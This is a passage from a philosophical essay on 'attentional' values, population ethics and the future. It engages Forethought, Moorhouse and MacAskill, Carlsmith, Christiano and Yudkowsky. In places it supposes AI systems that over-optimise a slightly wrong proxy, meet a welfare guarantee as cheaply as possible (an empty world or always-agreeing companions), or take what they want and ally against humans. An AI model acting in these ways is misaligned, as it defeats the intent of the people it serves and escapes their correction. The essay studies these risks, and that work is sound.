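An ordinary person might make 20 meaningful choices a day. If the AI can simulate minds, and every simulated minute takes the same computing power, it could produce many more meaningful choices by repeating a one-minute scene in which a woman decides to tell a friend about a struggle. A day has 1,440 minutes, so a day of repeating the scene would produce 1,440 meaningful choices, 72 times as many as a day of ordinary life. The AI would fill the world with copies of that scene. Each copy of the woman would pass Edelman's tests, because she would have many loosely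 connected reasons for opening up and would refuse to let a clone do it for her.

A defender of the attentional account can object that honesty was a value because it was part of a friendship, and that these women have only a memory of one, written by the AI. That seems right, but the AI could respond by counting whole friendships or whole lives instead. It would then look for the one that scored highest per unit of computing power, and repeat it.

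Most theories of what makes a population good imply that a world of identical lives can be better than a world of varied ones. This is a problem for them, according to *The Saturation View* (2026) from Forethought, the research organization that published *No Easy Eutopia*. Imagine a million people with different lives, some better than others, and a second world in which a million people all live a copy of the best of those lives. If we pair off the people in the two worlds, everyone in the second is at least as well off as their partner in the first, and some are better off. The world of copies is therefore better if two principles hold. The first is that a world is better when some people are better off and no one is worse off, and the second is that it doesn't matter who has which level of welfare. Forethought says nearly all views include both principles, even egalitarian ones, since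 the copies are all equally well off.

The proposed remedy is to count each near-duplicate of a life or an experience for less than the one before, so that their total value approaches a limit. An AI that maximized value this way would soon stop repeating the woman's minute. But it would need a measure of how similar two minutes are, and if that measure were slightly wrong, the AI might produce endless versions that differ only in the friend's sweater.

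The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that nobody benefits from this kind of variety. *The Reified Referent* develops his objection, arguing that a pattern that perhaps no one ever experiences can't matter morally in itself. The attentional account can explain why variety matters to someone who notices it, but no copy of the woman can notice that she has had this conversation before. Only someone who considers the whole world can see what is wrong with it, and that person would be judging an outcome.

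### Falling short without a maximizer

The future could also go badly even if no AI maximizes the wrong thing. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how good the future would be if humanity survived but people tried no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes. They call a future mostly great if it has at least half the value of the best one humanity could feasibly reach, and they think very few futures would qualify.

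Moorhouse and MacAskill first test a view close to the attentional account: the easygoing liberal view that the future will be mostly great if people are prosperous and free to live as they want. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" that fits this view, with a hundred billion happy people, no war and very little animal suffering. Then they list things that could still be badly wrong with this world, even if everyone in it approves of it.

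The most troubling example is digital minds. People might own them and treat them as software, leaving vast numbers with much worse lives than they could have had. Giving them full rights could also go wrong, because they might multiply quickly, outvote everyone else and run society by values that have little to do with human ones. Another example is outer space. If whoever gets there first can claim it, a few people may end up with nearly all the resources that anyone will ever have.

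Good personal values don't prevent this sort of mistake. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that since the agricultural revolution most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or other serious wrongs, and that often these didn't seem obviously wrong even to the victims. Many of those people were presumably honest friends and attentive parents. A society could have excellent values cards for friendship and child-rearing but none about attending to the minds running on its computers.

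Moorhouse and MacAskill's other main argument is about scale, and it's much less convincing for someone with attentional values. They measure value using gambles, so a future is less than half as good as the best one if a coin flip between the best future and extinction would be better than having that future for certain. If value increases in proportion to the resources people put to good use, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible, because humanity could in principle reach about 20 billion galaxies. On this view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. They admit that this can seem fanatical.

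One way to avoid this is to limit how much value a future can have, so that a fairly modest civilization could get close to the limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill think most such views are also demanding. If good and bad things count separately, each towards its own limit, a single star system's worth of bad things would keep a civilization spread over every reachable star from being mostly great. Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the limit makes the standard easier to meet, but then a tiny change in the balance can turn a future no better than extinction into a near-perfect one.

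The honest friend doesn't regret the conversations that nobody is having in other galaxies. She would probably refuse the coin flip, and she may have no ranking of futures detailed enough for Moorhouse and MacAskill's method, which assumes that a person can compare any two. So the arithmetic about galaxies mostly doesn't apply to her. The examples of moral catastrophe still do. She can't ignore the digital minds on the same grounds, because if they are suffering, that is bad however many galaxies are empty.

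A comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that our own world with all the harm and pain removed might fall far short of the best future without being barren. But Moorhouse and MacAskill's toy model, which multiplies factors together, can never give a negative result. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* calls this a major mistake, because people could easily produce a future that is worse than nothing.

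### Conditions and process in place of an end state

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if a society does reach a near-best future, it will probably have aimed at one. But aiming well may not require an outcome target that describes that future. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) recommends getting society into a good position to find its way to a good future, much as a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life can still see the point of an education. The essay suggests conditions that would help whatever people eventually decide, such as material abundance, a very low risk of catastrophe, and debate in which better arguments tend to win. It also recommends keeping many futures possible.

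Forethought defines viatopia as a state of society that is on track for a near-best future. This is a much safer aim than a finished utopia, since later generations have found many past visions of utopia appalling, but it still judges the process by an outcome. Someone with attentional values could keep viatopia's conditions and drop the near-best future as a target. She might want people to go on living by their values, and improving them, without any view about where this should end.

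In *On attunement*, Carlsmith gives a reason to leave the outcome open. He describes a receptive state in which a person is less concerned with herself and something outside her seems full of meaning. One of his examples comes from the novelist Zadie Smith, who for years thought Joni Mitchell's music was just noise. She still hated it when she heard it in the car on the way to Tintern Abbey. Then she walked around the ruins in the sun, found herself humming, and came to love the music so much that it makes her cry.

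Smith's attunement to Joni Mitchell's music differs from an attentional policy because she wasn't looking for anything in it. A values card written that morning wouldn't have mentioned the music, and an AI that made the world ideal for her values at the time would have excluded it. If people can discover values this way, anyone who fixes a target for the future now will probably leave out things people would later have found precious.

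Carlsmith worries about a future that has lost this receptiveness. The good future he imagines is a civilization that grows like a tree, in C. S. Lewis's phrase, and keeps adjusting itself. He contrasts this with a few powerful people working out the right values and then carrying them out. He also quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expects many people to go on living recognizable lives and changing slowly, even if technology would let them change faster. Christiano thinks the moral change we have most reason to trust involves people talking, refining their norms and raising new generations.

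Yudkowsky has a reply to this. A tree grows towards the light because it already has a mechanism that responds to light. In *Value is Fragile*, he argues that changing our morals for the better, rather than at random, requires a criterion for what counts as better, and that ours exists only in human brains. A process with the wrong criterion would grow steadily in the wrong direction.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Carlsmith notices that Lewis's tree sounds a lot like Coherent Extrapolated Volition, Yudkowsky's own idea of what people would want if they had "grown up farther together". In both, the future inherits human values in detail. But in Christiano's picture people carry those values themselves, by continuing to live and argue, so nobody has to write a complete description for a machine to optimize. Someone still has to ensure that the people survive, stay free of manipulation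 and keep enough influence to matter, and these are all outcomes. Carlsmith also wants an outcome, which is for attunement to flower fully in the future.

### Many agents sharing power

If nobody controls the future, perhaps nobody needs to have exactly the right values for it. Carlsmith observes that people already live together on roughly this basis. You don't know what your neighbor would do as the all-powerful ruler of the galaxies, and you don't need to know, because there are laws, rival powers and other checks. On this view, the alignment problem looks more like a problem about the balance of power than one about values.

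But Carlsmith doubts that sharing power is enough. If one AI wants staples and another wants thumbtacks, they might divide up the universe and each optimize its own part, or they might agree to act like a single agent with a combined utility function. Either way, someone who cares about neither staples nor thumbtacks is no better off than in a universe of paperclips. Carlsmith considers whether rivals might stop one another from going to extremes, so that each gets most but not all of what it wants, but he can't think of a convincing example.

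A reader who commented on his discussion suggested that people feel differently about how fragile value is because it seems more fragile when they picture someone specifying precise goals than when they picture a process that leads to outcomes nobody specified. If a single mind puts a slightly wrong idea of value into effect, nothing outside it corrects the mistake. When there are many agents, each wants the others to be considerate and tends to reward those who are, and one may care about something the rest overlooked. The reader concluded that value is only "kind of fragile", so having several attempts at getting it right helps a lot.

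This is persuasive as long as the agents need each other. An AI that can take what it wants has little reason to care whether people reward it. Carlsmith similarly argues that if nearly all the power belongs to agents who are indifferent to you, you should expect them to treat you badly. He thinks good agents need enough power to protect themselves, but not a dictator's power.

Another reader imagined an entirely selfish man and the rest of humanity, which doesn't share his values and is billions of times more powerful. Humanity could easily take everything he owns, but it mostly leaves him alone because of laws and moral norms. This doesn't quite answer Carlsmith, who was asking about futures where nobody with your values has any power. The selfish man still has some, because he has property and rights.

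Sharing power seems to work better for some values than for others. Someone who values being an honest friend needs a few friends and some free time, and it makes no difference to her if most of humanity would rather play chess. People with different ways of attending usually have nothing to fight over, whereas two maximizers with different goals compete for every galaxy. A commenter on Carlsmith's other essay noted that each new person slightly reduces everyone else's share of power and has somewhat different values, but he doubted he would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. He allowed that AIs might be different if they were warlike or formed an alliance against humans.

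### How much error "enough room" tolerates

So people with attentional values seem to need a guarantee of enough room to live by those values. This is a threshold, so someone who wants it met can stop pursuing it once it is met. Carlsmith raises the objection that a less optimized future sounds like a worse one. But a threshold has a practical advantage, because people can leave a margin for their own mistakes.

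Suppose each person needs 100 units of resources to live by her values, planners think the figure is 80, and society has 1,000 units per person. If the planners don't trust their estimate, they can guarantee each person 160 units, which covers the error and uses only 16% of what society has. A maximizer with a slightly wrong proxy has no such safety margin, because pursuing the proxy harder causes the damage.

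The margin covers only errors in how much is guaranteed. Other errors depend on who applies the guarantee. The comparison below is between a society whose members can complain and revise the guarantee, and a powerful AI that aims to use resources for something else and meets the guarantee with as few as possible.

| Error in the guarantee | People can revise it | An AI meets it as cheaply as possible |
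| --- | --- | --- |
| The amount is a little too low. | People are cramped until someone raises it. | People stay cramped. |
| It leaves out a condition, such as friends who can disagree with you. | People probably still have such friends, and can add the condition if they start to lose them. | The AI supplies companions who always agree, if they cost less. |
| It doesn't cover digital minds. | They may suffer until enough people notice. | They get nothing. |
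| It requires that everyone have enough room, but not that anyone exist. | It makes no difference, because people do exist. | An empty world satisfies it. |

With the AI, "enough room" again becomes a target that can be slightly wrong. The AI is minimizing cost rather than maximizing room, but it will still sacrifice whatever the guarantee leaves out, like the robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. An AI with no other goals could also cause trouble if it kept trying to make the guarantee more certain, as with the target of preventing starvation.

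In the society that can revise its guarantee, most slight errors stay slight. The exception is an error about who counts, because digital minds may have no way to complain and the people who could change the rule may never think about them. It's hard to call this error slight, even though one missing line in a law might be enough to cause it.

Revision also depends on people noticing that something is wrong. The easiest way to give everyone enough room might be to change people so that they need less of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people in the future could engineer their own preferences, and their children's, to be highly satisfied with mediocre circumstances. As with value capture, nobody would complain. A rule against such changes might help, but someone would have to decide which changes it covered, and it should still allow changes like falling in love with Joni Mitchell.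 Christiano's slow pace of change seems more promising, because it gives older people time to notice losses that younger people no longer feel.
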